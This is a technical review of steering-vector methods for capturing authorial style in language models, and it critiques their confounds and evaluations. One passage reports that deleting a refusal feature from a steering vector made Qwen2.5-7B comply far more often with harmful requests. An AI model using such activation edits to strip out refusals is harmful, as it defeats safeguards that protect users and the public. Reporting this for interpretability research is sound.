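Zhang and colleagues' StyleVector method doesn't require balanced topics, because a language model writes a neutral counterpart to each of the user's texts from the same input. If a positive text about food is paired with a neutral one about the same food, the difference is (4, 1) − (4, 0) = (0, 1), no matter how many of the user's texts are about food.

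Subtracting one text from another to remove the content assumes that both make the same points. This is reasonable for headlines, which have to fit the same article. It is less reasonable for film reviews, where the model writing the neutral version may see only the film's title, the user's rating and the review's heading, and has to invent the rest. If the user praises the acting and the neutral review summarises the plot, the difference includes acting. Averaging over many reviews removes occasional differences like this, but if a user always discusses the acting, their vector will still promote discussion of acting.

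Pairing doesn't remove an interaction either. If praise of food adds another (1, 0), the difference within each pair is (5, 1) − (4, 0) = (1, 1) instead of (0, 1).

The scores for this method can't show whether content has leaked into the vector, because a vector that carries the user's favourite subjects into the output may score higher on ROUGE and METEOR. Popp and colleagues' comparison of paired and unpaired vectors has a similar weakness, because their classifier also responded to topic. Leakage could therefore have raised the unpaired vectors' scores.

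### Keeping only the words that a user's history predicts

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, object that a user's texts contain a lot of material that has nothing to do with the user, such as common linking phrases. Their method, also called SteerX, looks for the tokens that do depend on the user. For each token hₜ in an earlier text, it calculates

Δₜ = log p(hₜ | other texts by the user, context) − log p(hₜ | context)

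This is a counterfactual comparison between a model that has seen the user's other texts and one that has not. Suppose the other texts raise the probability of "gem" in a film review from 0.02 to 0.06. Δ is then ln 3, or about 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.0 for reviews, so SteerX keeps the word. If the probability of "the" rises from 0.30 to 0.33, Δ is only about 0.1 and SteerX drops it.

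The remaining tokens are a disconnected list, so a language model turns them into a fluent description of the user's writing. The researchers subtract the model's activation on a neutral text from its activation on this description. They then combine this new difference with Zhang and colleagues' original one, giving the new difference 60% of the weight for reviews and 90% for Reddit posts.

The SteerX experiments used the 100 most active users in each of two datasets, with two sizes of Qwen3. Some combined SteerX with context steering, which amplifies the effect of a user's history on the next-token scores without changing the activations. The table gives METEOR scores against the users' real texts.

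| Method | Reviews, 8B | Posts, 8B | Reviews, 14B | Posts, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Style vector | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Style vector with SteerX | 0.214 | 0.194 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Context steering | 0.217 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.224 |
| Context steering with SteerX | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.224 | 0.233 |

SteerX improved the style vector by about 2% on the smaller model and made almost no difference on the larger one. Most of the bigger gains came with context steering, which doesn't use a style vector.

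The bigger problem is that the filter doesn't separate style from content. If someone often writes about dogs, their other texts will make the word "dog" more likely, and SteerX will keep it. The experiment made this even more likely by using the two earlier texts that best matched the new prompt. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to isolate style in the narrow sense. They call the tokens that SteerX keeps "preference-driven", and a person's preferences include the subjects they write about.

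Their example, a review of the film *Marley & Me*, is also weaker than it looks, because the prompt already contained a rating of 5.0 and a heading that begins "Don't let the previews fool you". The steered review calls the film a "five-star movie" and ends with the same six words, so what sounds like a real person's habit may have been copied from the prompt.

The description may introduce its own confound. It is a third-person summary, while the neutral text is a review or a post. The difference between them therefore includes the difference between describing a writer and writing a review or post, which is not specific to any user.

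### Running two models on the same input

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, argue that plain subtraction needs closely matched texts, which are expensive to produce. They keep the input the same and change the model instead. First they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on formal texts, and another on informal texts. Then they run the model on the same input with and without the adapter, and subtract:

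Δv = f(model with adapter, d) − f(model without adapter, d)

Here d is the input and f is the average of one layer's outputs over the tokens generated in response. The method reverses the sign of the informal differences, uses PCA to keep the eight directions along which the differences vary most, and takes a type of median, which outliers affect less than an average. It uses the adapters only to find the vector, which it then adds to the ordinary model.

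The input's content cancels because it is the same on both sides, but any content the adapter has learned remains. Suppose researchers train an adapter on positive texts that are mostly about food. The easiest way to make the model's output resemble those texts may be to push every activation towards food as well as praise. The difference would then include food content even if the input were about tax. The two models' answers may also differ in content, and this would affect the result because f averages over generated tokens.

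Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the adapters to group texts in the same style and separate texts in different styles. But if the formal texts are mostly about work and the informal ones about hobbies, the adapters can separate them by topic. Their results also show that fine-tuning can pick up more than style. A rival method that blends two fine-tuned models produced answers of about 100 tokens, matching the length of its training data, while the other methods produced about 500.

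The main test steered Qwen2.5-7B towards more or less complex explanations, which GPT-4.1 scored for difficulty from 1 to 10:

| Version of the method | Steered towards complex | Steered towards simple |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.42 | 2.77 |
| Without the objective that pushes styles apart | 8.24 | 3.01 |
| Without subtracting the unadapted model | 7.90 | 2.85 |
| Last token only, instead of an average over tokens | 4.26 | 4.73 |

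The subtraction helps, but averaging over tokens matters far more. Ordinary difference-of-averages steering did nearly as well as the full method once it averaged over tokens, with scores of 8.00 and 2.85. The full method had a larger advantage for formality, scoring 8.61 when steered towards formal writing, compared with 6.83 for the ordinary vector.

The researchers also trained a single adapter on simple answers alone, without the objective that pushes styles apart. Its vector scored 2.80 for simple writing and, with the sign reversed, 8.40 for complex writing. A contrasting set of texts may therefore be unnecessary, though the vector could still include any differences in topic between the simple answers and what the model would normally write.

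Difficulty scores don't measure whether the content stayed the same, and a published example suggests that it did not. The model was asked whether electric and magnetic fields influence space and time. When it was steered towards simplicity, its answer was that they "do not directly change spacetime". With moderate steering towards complexity, the answer was that strong fields can slightly alter the geometry of spacetime, and with stronger steering it included the Einstein–Maxwell equations. These answers differ in vocabulary, but the first also contradicts the second. Perhaps no vector for complexity could avoid this, since a simpler explanation usually leaves things out. Still, the example is a reason not to treat success on complexity as evidence that the method isolates style.

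### Taking the difference apart

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, accept that subtraction leaves a mixture and try to sort it afterwards. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, has four steps:

1. They match each token's activation from the target texts with the most similar activation from a batch of contrasting texts, and subtract.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, about four of which are active for any one difference. Its decoder has no offset, so it has to rebuild each difference entirely from feature directions.
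3. They steer the model with each feature, and a language model describes how the answers change.
4. Language models vote on which features to keep, based on whether they are relevant, consistent with their descriptions and distinct from one another.

One experiment contrasted PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions and answers, with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, the method found separate features for cell-signalling terms, medical treatments, research findings and diseases. Most of these are topics, but presenting an answer as research findings is partly a matter of register. One could try using that feature alone to get the style of a research paper without the medical content.

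To test whether the features were more specific than the original vector, the difference of averages, the researchers steered 128 answers with each one, asked a language model to name the main concept in each answer, and measured how similar the names were. Depending on the model and layer, average similarity ranged from 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference of averages and from 0.33 to 0.46 for the features. This supports their claim that the difference is a mixture. It is weaker evidence for the autoencoder, because singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, scored higher in three of the four settings. The filtering also accounts for part of the improvement.

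Hiramatsu and colleagues also tested whether removing one part of a mixture has the expected effect, and it clearly did in only one of four settings. They made a vector for unsafe answers, found features within it that represented refusing a request, and deleted one of them. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score for complying with harmful requests from 0.057 to 0.352 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other three settings, the score stayed below 0.09.

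Matching similar activations should reduce the problem of unequal topics, because it will tend to pair praise of food with complaints about food. Interaction is harder to deal with. If every text is about food and praise of food adds (1, 0), every difference is (1, 2). Nothing in the data then leads the autoencoder to split this into food and tone, because the two never occur separately. Including texts about travel would supply some differences of (0, 2), but the sparsest solution might be one feature for (1, 2), meaning "praise of food", and another for (0, 2), meaning "praise of travel".

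Nobody has shown that the method can extract a clean style. The filtering could even discard stylistic features, because Hiramatsu and colleagues list "subtle stylistic shifts" among the things an unwanted feature may represent. They also acknowledge that the features depend on the random starting point, the sample and the size of the dictionary, and that no human checked the descriptions.

### What machine-made pairs taught a model about headlines

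All of these methods depend on a person or program deciding which texts share content and which share style. The best example of how this can go wrong is Wibisono and Wang's main experiment, where the network learned grammar instead of style. That experiment used embeddings and no steering, so it is only indirect evidence about steering.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote two versions of each headline. The first was meant to keep the content but change the style, and the second to keep the grammar but change the subject to university life, without reusing any of the original nouns, verbs or adjectives.

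Even the published examples contain errors. One original reads "Whoopi Goldberg tells racist fantasy fans to 'get a job'". In the partner that was supposed to keep the content, she addresses "Fans of Racist Fantasy", although the original most naturally means that the fans are racist, not the fantasy. The three published partners of this kind also capitalise nearly every word, unlike the originals, so a network could learn that capital letters are part of style.

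In the same-style partner for the Goldberg headline, academic critics advise student protesters to "secure a scholarship". It has the same grammar as the original, but whether it has the same style is debatable, because a tabloid and a broadsheet can use the same sentence structure and still sound quite different.

The trained network also leaked content. Given a headline about a court ruling on gerrymandering and a style example about AI delivering cash aid in Togo, it produced "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City". This dropped the court and the gerrymandering, and "Delivers" seems to have come from the headline meant to supply only the style.

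The method did better on short, artificial restaurant reviews. This time the same-style partners had the opposite sentiment, so sentiment counted as content. The researchers rewrote ten reviews in 100 styles each, and the average sentiment stayed on the correct side of neutral for nine of the ten. The exception was a complaint about oversalted chicken, which became positive on average. In their experiment with food and drink reviews, different pairs had made sentiment count as style, and the same method separated it from the topic almost perfectly.

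### What a contrast can guarantee

Experimenters can give both groups of texts the same mix of content by balancing topics or writing better pairs. But whether style and content combine additively depends on the model, so better texts can reduce the effect of any interaction between them without removing it.

Deleting the food direction would work in both versions of the example, because it also turns (1, 2) into (0, 2). The drawback is that a complaint about food, (4, −1), becomes (4, 1) instead of (5, 1), the activation for ordinary praise of food. This is a worthwhile trade-off for text style transfer, which aims to change the tone without adding more food. But the experimenter has to know which direction to delete. Text in which a family spends all of 1980 eating is easy to notice, whereas a vector that made answers slightly more likely to mention money could go unnoticed for a long time.

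Even a vector with no content in it may change the content of the output, because later layers may have learned from ordinary writing that certain tones go with certain subjects. A contrast can only give guarantees about the average difference between two sets of activations, so testing whether the model's answers keep their content requires new texts.

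## Is an author's style one direction or several?

A style vector with no content in it could still blend several writing habits. Zhang and colleagues suspected this of their single vector for each user. Tran and colleagues tried to separate the habits with Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S), which builds one vector for each of several aspects of an author's writing and then merges them. They tested it on text style transfer, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B.

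### One vector per aspect

A3S starts from a sample of the target author's writing, such as a string of Reddit posts. Tran and colleagues took seven aspects of style from books on rhetoric and composition: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax, and surface features such as capitals and emojis. For each aspect, the model rewrites the sample to reverse that aspect while changing as little else as possible. If the sample were "My stupid train was late again", the tone rewrite might be "My train was late again, which is fine", and the perspective rewrite might be "Her stupid train was late again".

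The vector for aspect d is

v(d) = h(exemplar) − h̄(rewrites for d)

where h is the average activation over a text's tokens at one layer, and h̄ averages this over four rewrites. The main experiments merged only the four aspects that did best on development data: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure.

The merging step gives every number in every vector its own weight. The weight depends on two things: the number's size compared with the numbers in the same position in the other vectors, and how well its whole vector agrees in direction with the others. Suppose the tone vector is (3, 1) and the structure vector is (3, −2). They agree on the first number and conflict on the second. A plain average gives (3, −0.5), where the conflicting numbers mostly cancel out. Weighting gives (6.7, −1.6), or (3, −0.72) when scaled to the same first number, so the larger of the two conflicting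 numbers keeps more of its influence.

Finally, A3S chooses a steering strength for each input without measuring style. It tries several strengths and rejects outputs that repeat themselves or never finish. Among the rest, it favours strong steering and long outputs, with a penalty for distorting the model's next-token probabilities.

### How similar are the aspect vectors?

Tran and colleagues compared the vectors for six aspects, averaging over 15 authors. The two vectors in every pair pointed in much the same direction. When they removed the first principal component, the main direction the vectors share, the vectors in 60% of the pairs pointed against each other. The researchers call the shared part an authorship backbone and treat what remains as specific to each aspect.

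Some of the alignment between an author's aspect vectors comes from how they are built. According to the paper's appendix, the positive text is the same exemplar for every aspect, so all of an author's vectors contain the same h(exemplar). If the activations were pure noise, unrelated to style, two vectors made from entirely separate texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0, while two with the same positive text would have a similarity of about 0.5, because that text contributes half of each vector's squared length. Averaging four independent rewrites would reduce the noise from the rewrites and raise the similarity to 0.8. However, the paper also reports deterministic decoding, which would normally produce the same rewrite all four times, so 0.5 may be the fairer comparison. High similarity between aspect vectors is therefore weak evidence that they share an author's style.

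Removing the direction that the vectors share also creates some of the conflict. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but removing their shared direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. With six vectors, even unrelated remainders would have similarities of about −0.2 after this step, so nearly every pair would be negative. The pattern of the conflicts is therefore more informative than their number. Perspective and structure pointed against syntax and vocabulary, which suggests that the model treats the organisation of a text differently from its wording.

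On average, the remainders were 63% as long as the original vectors. The shared part is still longer, because the two parts are at right angles and their lengths don't add up to 100%. For example, the vector (4, 3) has a length of 5, so its parts are 80% and 60% of its length. The published standard deviations across authors for perspective and structure are 0.49 and 0.47, which is impossible for a ratio that stays between 0 and 1 and averages over 0.8. The calculation may differ from the paper's description.

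Tran and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites changed the intended aspect. For each aspect, GPT-4.1 scored 200 rewrites for changes in all six. Purity is the share of rewrites in which the intended aspect changed most. The last column gives the StyleCAV similarity between the exemplar and Llama's output when the researchers steered with that aspect alone.

| Aspect | Purity | Length of remainder | Style score alone |
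|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.37 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.36 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.55 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.82 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.83 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.83 | 0.399 |

Three-quarters of the rewrites meant to change structure changed something else at least as much. The aspects whose rewrites were least pure also have the largest remainders, so the remainders may contain side effects of the rewriting as well as style.

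The vectors' names may also mislead us. Of the vectors used alone, the figurative one worked best, but figurative language changed more than any other feature in only half of its rewrites. When an exemplar is plain, the prompt specifies metaphors and rich sensory detail. For an ordinary Reddit user, the "figurative" vector may therefore point mostly from flowery prose to plain posts.

A list of aspects from rhetoric may not match the way a model organises style. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce LUAR's predictions of which texts share an author. The correlation was 0.79 when they described each text by its similarity to clusters of authors found in LUAR's own space, and 0.39 and 0.56 when they used two ready-made lists of style categories. The clusters had an advantage because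 they came from the same collection of texts, and LUAR is an embedding model rather than a language model. Still, the result supports looking for aspects in the activations, which Tran and colleagues suggest as future work.

### Do the remainders matter?

Tran and colleagues steered Llama with different parts of the vectors to test whether the remainders carry any style. They scored the outputs by StyleCAV similarity to the exemplar on the Reddit development set, where the unsteered model scores −0.196.

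| Vector added | Strength 0.4 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | 0.088 | 0.267 |
| Merged remainders only | −0.218 | −0.166 |
| Shared part and averaged remainders | 0.211 | 0.315 |
| Shared part and merged remainders | 0.241 | 0.339 |
| Original aspect vectors, averaged | 0.211 | 0.317 |
| Original aspect vectors, merged | 0.287 | 0.378 |

At strength 0.5, adding the merged remainders to the shared part raised the score from 0.267 to 0.339, while reversing their sign lowered it to 0.153. This is the best evidence that the remainders carry some style, because the two edits should be about the same size, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. On their own, the remainders score below zero, as does the unsteered model, so they seem to do almost nothing without the shared part.

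The shared part accounts for 87% of the total gain over the unsteered model at strength 0.5, and 65% at strength 0.4. The smaller differences in the table may be partly chance. When the researchers increased the weight on the remainders from 0.5 to 0.75, the score fell from 0.310 to 0.298 before rising again, so a gap like the one between 0.315 and 0.339 is hard to interpret.

Using more aspects didn't always help. With the strength chosen separately for each input, the figurative vector alone scored 0.463, figurative language and tone together scored 0.483, and the four chosen aspects scored 0.485. Merging all seven lowered the score to 0.388. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found a similar problem when combining up to four vectors for different stylistic traits. All four methods it tested, including adding each vector at a different layer, weakened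 the traits as the number of vectors grew. This may affect A3S less because its vectors already have so much in common.

After merging, A3S adds a single vector at each layer, as StyleVector does, so the experiments compare ways of finding a good direction for an author. They can't show that a model needs several directions to write like someone. The single-vector baseline, which contrasts the exemplar with a neutral rewrite, scored 0.055, but the figurative vector, which also comes from a single kind of contrast, scored 0.463. The benefit may come more from using opposite rewrites instead of neutral ones than from using several aspects. Tran and colleagues could test this by asking for one rewrite that is opposite in every respect.

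### Transfer to Reddit, Twitter and longer texts

The main tests covered 1,496 tweets, 100 longer pieces and 3,600 pairings of a Reddit post with a target author. The table gives StyleCAV scores for Qwen, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The figures in brackets are the length of the output relative to the source. TinyStyler is a separate small model trained to rewrite text from style embeddings.

| Method | Reddit | Twitter | Longer texts |
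|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for an imitation | 0.737 (14.26) | 0.679 (4.40) | 0.747 (1.50) |
| Prompt describing the author's register | 0.533 (25.56) | 0.431 (3.50) | 0.612 (1.25) |
| Single vector | 0.655 (1.58) | 0.737 (1.20) | 0.701 (0.97) |
| TinyStyler | 0.788 (4.40) | 0.811 (2.33) | 0.714 (0.32) |
| A3S | 0.678 (1.26) | 0.756 (1.16) | 0.715 (1.00) |

The prompt asking for an imitation scored well mostly because the model copied the exemplar. On Reddit, the output's ROUGE-L overlap with the exemplar was 0.411, compared with 0.044 for A3S. Describing the author's register in the prompt led to less copying but a much weaker match in style.

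A3S scored higher on style than the single vector on all three tests, but only by about 0.02. It also kept the meaning slightly better, with an SBERT score of 0.821 on Reddit compared with 0.770 for the single vector. With Llama, the gain in style was larger, but A3S kept less of the meaning. On Twitter, it raised the style score from 0.567 to 0.763 and lowered the SBERT score from 0.704 to 0.551.

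The comparison with TinyStyler is harder to judge. TinyStyler had higher StyleCAV scores on Reddit and Twitter, but its outputs were several times longer than the source, and a longer text gives an embedding model more style to detect. TinyStyler also takes StyleCAV-type embeddings as input, which may favour it on this measure. Tran and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the two systems on 70 Reddit items, with three judgements for each. People chose A3S 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, A3S won 61.6% of the judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.3% to 69.7%.

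This is a real advantage, especially since TinyStyler had trained on Reddit posts from the same collection. However, the researchers chose the shortest items to save reading time, so the sample probably excluded many of TinyStyler's longest outputs, and we don't know how A3S would do on longer items. GPT-4.1 also preferred A3S, in 71.2% of decided cases on Reddit, 80.8% on Twitter and 93.9% on longer texts. On the longer texts, TinyStyler's outputs were only a third as long as the source, which may explain much of the difference. Neither the people nor GPT-4.1 compared A3S with a single vector, so we can't tell from their preferences whether several aspects are better than one.

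A further test used formality, where only one attribute has to change. Tran and colleagues expected A3S to lose its advantage here. It did lose its advantage over TinyStyler, with GPT-4.1 preferring A3S in 50% of cases and TinyStyler in 45%. Its advantage over the single vector depended on whether the text was being made more or less formal. When Llama made formal text informal, A3S scored 0.772 and the single vector 0.457, a bigger gap than in any of the tests on authors. When Llama made informal text formal, the scores were 0.568 and 0.563. If the advantage came from combining many aspects of a style, it should not be largest when only formality changes.

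### The author's style, or any human's?

Every A3S vector subtracts text that a language model wrote from text that a person wrote. Suppose that a human text's activation is the sum of its content c, a part H that all human writing shares, and a part A that is specific to the author. A rewrite by the model has the same content, a part M that all of the model's writing shares, and a part O(d) that expresses the opposite of aspect d. The vector is then

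v(d) = (c + H + A) − (c + M + O(d)) = (H − M) + A − O(d)

Both H − M and A are the same for every aspect, so the shared part contains both, but only A is specific to the author. If H − M is much larger than A, the "authorship backbone" is mostly a direction from machine writing to human writing, and any other author's vector would work nearly as well. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared part could partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites.

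StyleVector has the same problem, and the translation experiment with sparse features showed that a model can become more human-like without getting much closer to a particular translator. The formality results also fit this explanation. Informal writing is further from a language model's usual prose than formal writing is, so steering away from that prose should help more when the target is informal.

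One sample output also looks more like a caricature of careless posting than like the exemplar's author. In the source text, a footballer is "practically untouchable", and the A3S version begins "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!" The published part of the exemplar has some words in capitals but no misspellings like this one.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, found a similar shared direction across different authors. They wanted to describe every writer by five coordinates: classicism, ornateness, narrativity, emotionality and analyticity. For each one, they chose representative books, such as *Robinson Crusoe* for narrativity and *Mrs. Dalloway* for emotionality, and contrasted passages from them with neutral rewrites by GPT-4. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, all five vectors shared a large component that pointed from the neutral rewrites to the original books. Because the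 books were by different authors, this component can't be specific to one author's style.

The common component could partly represent the difference between new and repeated text, as well as the difference between human and machine writing. To get the activations, the researchers gave the model the neutral rewrite followed by either the original passage or the same rewrite again. They removed the common component from the five axes to make the axes more distinct, but still steered along it as a sixth direction so that outputs would be as expressive as the target book.

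Language models have directions that separate human from machine text. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) found such a direction at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B and used these directions to detect AI-written text. When training and test texts came from the same source, the detector's AUC was at least 0.998. When it was trained on one language model's writing and tested on another's, its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, stayed above 92 out of 100. In all four models examined, words such as "endeavors" and "utilizing" lay at the machine end, while the human end was more casual.

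These directions came from logistic regression. When the detector instead used a plain difference of averages, as most steering work does, it often did little better than guessing in the hardest transfer tests. This matters less for A3S, which steers the same kind of text it used to find the vector. But Vishnyakov and Gaintseva only classified texts, so they didn't show that these directions change how a model writes, or that they match the shared part of an author's vectors.

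One way to cancel H − M is to put human writing on both sides of the contrast. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, Konen and colleagues' method contrasted the target style with other styles, presumably those of other authors. With Qwen, it scored well below the single vector on StyleCAV (0.512 against 0.655 on Reddit, and 0.503 against 0.737 on Twitter). The differences on LUAR were much smaller (0.651 against 0.660 on Reddit, and 0.727 against 0.740 on Twitter). We would expect the lower StyleCAV scores if much of the single vector's success came from sounding human, but differences in topic could also explain them.

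*Fints* (2025) also uses human writing on both sides of the comparison. The model processes the same request twice, once with examples from the user's own history and once with examples from other people's. However, the user's examples are relevant to the request and the other people's are deliberately irrelevant, so the difference between the two runs includes relevance as well as authorship.

There is some evidence that the aspect vectors contain something specific to the author. Tran and colleagues tested whether new text by the target author lay further along each vector than text by another author. Both texts were human, so a vector that represented only H − M would succeed half the time. Most aspects separated the authors best in the middle layers. But the author-specific part might be a favourite subject rather than style, and the test measured only recognition, which is easier than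 producing the author's text.

Popp and colleagues describe a test that would help settle the question. An experimenter would build several vectors for each author from separate samples of their writing, and check whether each author's vectors are more similar to each other than to other authors' vectors. Popp and colleagues didn't run this test on their own vectors. Their classifier's scores can't replace it, because the classifier matches each output with real abstracts by known authors. Making every output sound more human could help the classifier find the right author by topic, even if the vectors contained no information about individual authors.

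Tran and colleagues may already have the outputs for another test. They rewrote every Reddit source text in the style of each of 15 authors, so they could compare each output with all 15 exemplars and count how often the intended author's exemplar is the closest match. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, and A3S would do no better if it only made text sound human.

An experimenter may also be able to remove the shared part without mixing up topics, because each author's vector compares texts with the same content. Subtracting the average of many authors' vectors from each one would cancel the H − M part and leave the difference between A and the average author. Steering with that difference would show how much of an author's style the method captures.

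### Several vectors for one user

People also write differently in different situations, so one vector may not be enough. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each user one global vector and several local ones. Its method, GLASS, groups a user's past requests by their wording and builds a local vector for each group. For each new request, GLASS finds the nearest group, then adds that group's vector at one layer and the global vector at another.

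GLASS computes the global vector by averaging sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature activations over everything the user wrote and decoding the result. It doesn't subtract anything, so the vector also contains the user's usual topics and whatever is common to all text. For example, the decoder's offset contributes the same amount to every user's vector.

The local vectors do come from a contrast. In the positive case, the model reads the user's real text after helpful examples from the same user, while in the negative case it writes its own answer after examples from other users. The contrast is therefore again between human and machine writing. Chen and colleagues also inject the global vector only in the positive case, so the difference may include traces of it.

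They tested GLASS with Llama-3-8B on the texts of 200 users. These are the ROUGE-L scores against what the users really wrote:

| Vectors added | News headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.388 |
| Local only | 0.138 | 0.390 |
| Global only | 0.155 | 0.410 |
| Global and local | 0.164 | 0.430 |

StyleVector scored 0.152 and 0.394 in the same tests. The local vectors added little by themselves but improved on the global vector. This doesn't show that a user needs several local vectors, because removing them also removed the only contrast in the method. A single local vector built from all of a user's texts might have worked just as well. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the number of groups for each user scored higher on product reviews than using a fixed number (0.129 vs. 0.123), but they don't report results for a single group. GLASS still scored 0.158 on headlines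 with one past text per user, even though one text can't reveal several ways of writing.

The local vectors also had little chance to help in these tests, because each test covered a single kind of writing, such as headlines. The groups therefore probably reflected subjects more than situations. Chen and colleagues note that people may use different registers in emails, academic papers and social media posts, and call for tests that include them. Such a test would need all three kinds of writing from each person, and would have to compare several vectors per person with one vector made from the same texts.

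## Does whatever recognises a style also produce it?

Even if we could identify an author's writing every time from Tran and colleagues' aspect vectors, this would not show that the model uses them when it writes. Many people can recognise a Scottish accent without being able to put one on, and a language model may likewise contain information about a style without that information affecting what it writes.

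### From detection to use

A sceptic about probes and style features can argue in three steps:

1. A probe or feature that responds to a style shows only that information about the style is present in the activations.
2. Information can be present without being used, because later layers may ignore it when they calculate the next word.
3. A vector that changes the output may work by a route the model doesn't normally take, so successful steering doesn't show how the model produces the style by itself.

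The first step is hard to dispute, even for probes as accurate as Konen and colleagues'. A small example shows how the second could be true. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, both higher on average in formal texts than in informal ones. The first is higher by 0.2 and typically varies by 0.1 within each group. The second is higher by 2 and varies by 1. The two numbers separate the groups equally well. Here, a well-trained probe weights each number by its difference divided by its variance. The weights are 20 and 2, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the first number.

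Now suppose that later layers use only the second number. Moving one unit along the probe's direction changes that number by 0.1, so steering along it has little effect. Moving one unit along the difference of averages, (0.2, 2), changes it by almost 1.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identifies the directions in which a change most affects later layers, and trains probes that can use only those directions. The restricted probes steered much better than ordinary ones, often about as well as the difference of averages. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary probes. So most of what the ordinary probes could detect was also available in directions that affect the output, but their training did not favour those directions.

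An experimenter can test the second step by ablation, which means removing the information while the model writes, and then checking whether the style disappears too. Steering is also relevant to this step, because a vector can only work if later layers respond to it. Testing the third step requires comparing steered activations with the model's activations when an ordinary prompt asks for the style.

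The comparisons so far partly support the sceptic. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, replaced a model's activation at one layer with the activation it naturally has when performing a different task. This had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers too. Steering vectors as long as the natural change were about as ineffective. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. These experiments tested tasks, not styles, but the same check would be easy to run for formality by measuring how far the request "write formally" moves the activation and comparing that distance with the length of λv.

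*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt can reproduce the internal state that steering creates. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so it is less damaging than it sounds. A steered activation could differ from a natural one by a billionth, and later layers would process both alike.

How far steering moves activations from their natural range matters more. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that adding a vector moved activations far outside that range in problems such as finding the day four days after Monday. If a model represents the days of the week in a ring, a straight line between two of them cuts across the middle, where no day lies. Formality isn't cyclical, so a straight line may suit it better.

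*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares a model's activations with and without an instruction, token by token, and trains a steering method to imitate the difference. The effect of a prompt, unlike that of an ordinary steering vector, can vary from one token to the next. For style, the closest evidence is still Scalena and colleagues' finding that probes trained on prompted translations also recognised successful SAE steering. However, the activations could have differed in any direction the probes didn't measure.

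### Several ways to recognise a rhetorical question

The rhetorical question "Who would ever agree with this?" makes a criticism that a writer could also state directly, so the choice between the two is largely one of style. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines how such questions are represented in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are much larger than most models studied in this field.

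They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, which human annotators had marked as rhetorical or as genuine requests for information. For each collection, they computed a difference of averages and trained two kinds of linear classifier. The trained classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. When they applied directions from one collection to the other, the AUC was still around 0.7 to 0.8.

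It would be natural to conclude that the models have a single direction for rhetorical questions, slightly blurred by the change of website. Yao and colleagues tested this by ranking the same texts twice, once with the direction from Twitter and once with the direction from Reddit, and comparing the top fifth of each ranking. They measured the overlap as

J = (texts in both top fifths) / (texts in either)

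J for the top fifths often fell below 0.2. If each top fifth contained 100 texts, a J of 0.2 would mean that the two lists shared about 33. Two random rankings would share about 20, for a J of 0.11, so the directions agree only slightly more than chance. The bottom fifths overlapped more, at 0.3 to 0.4, which suggests that genuine questions are more alike than rhetorical ones.

The top-ranked texts suggest what each direction responds to. For the Reddit direction, they tended to be long arguments in which a question introduces the next point, such as a passage on human vanity with the question "Who but us cares?" Short outbursts like "Wait, what?" tended to rank highest for the Twitter direction. However, its second-ranked text was a set of questions about a dispute over visitation rights, which the annotators had correctly marked as requests for information. Length may explain part of the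 contrast, since the top 1% of texts averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction.

The directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.4. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0, so these two are partly aligned. Some of the mismatch may come from the method. The Reddit probes had only 384 training examples, and each probe could use only the 64 main directions of variation in its own collection, which differ between the two collections.

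Even so, the result is a reason for caution with any probe. Two directions can have similar accuracy while responding to different things, so a high score on new data doesn't establish that the model has one representation of a style, or that the probe has found it.

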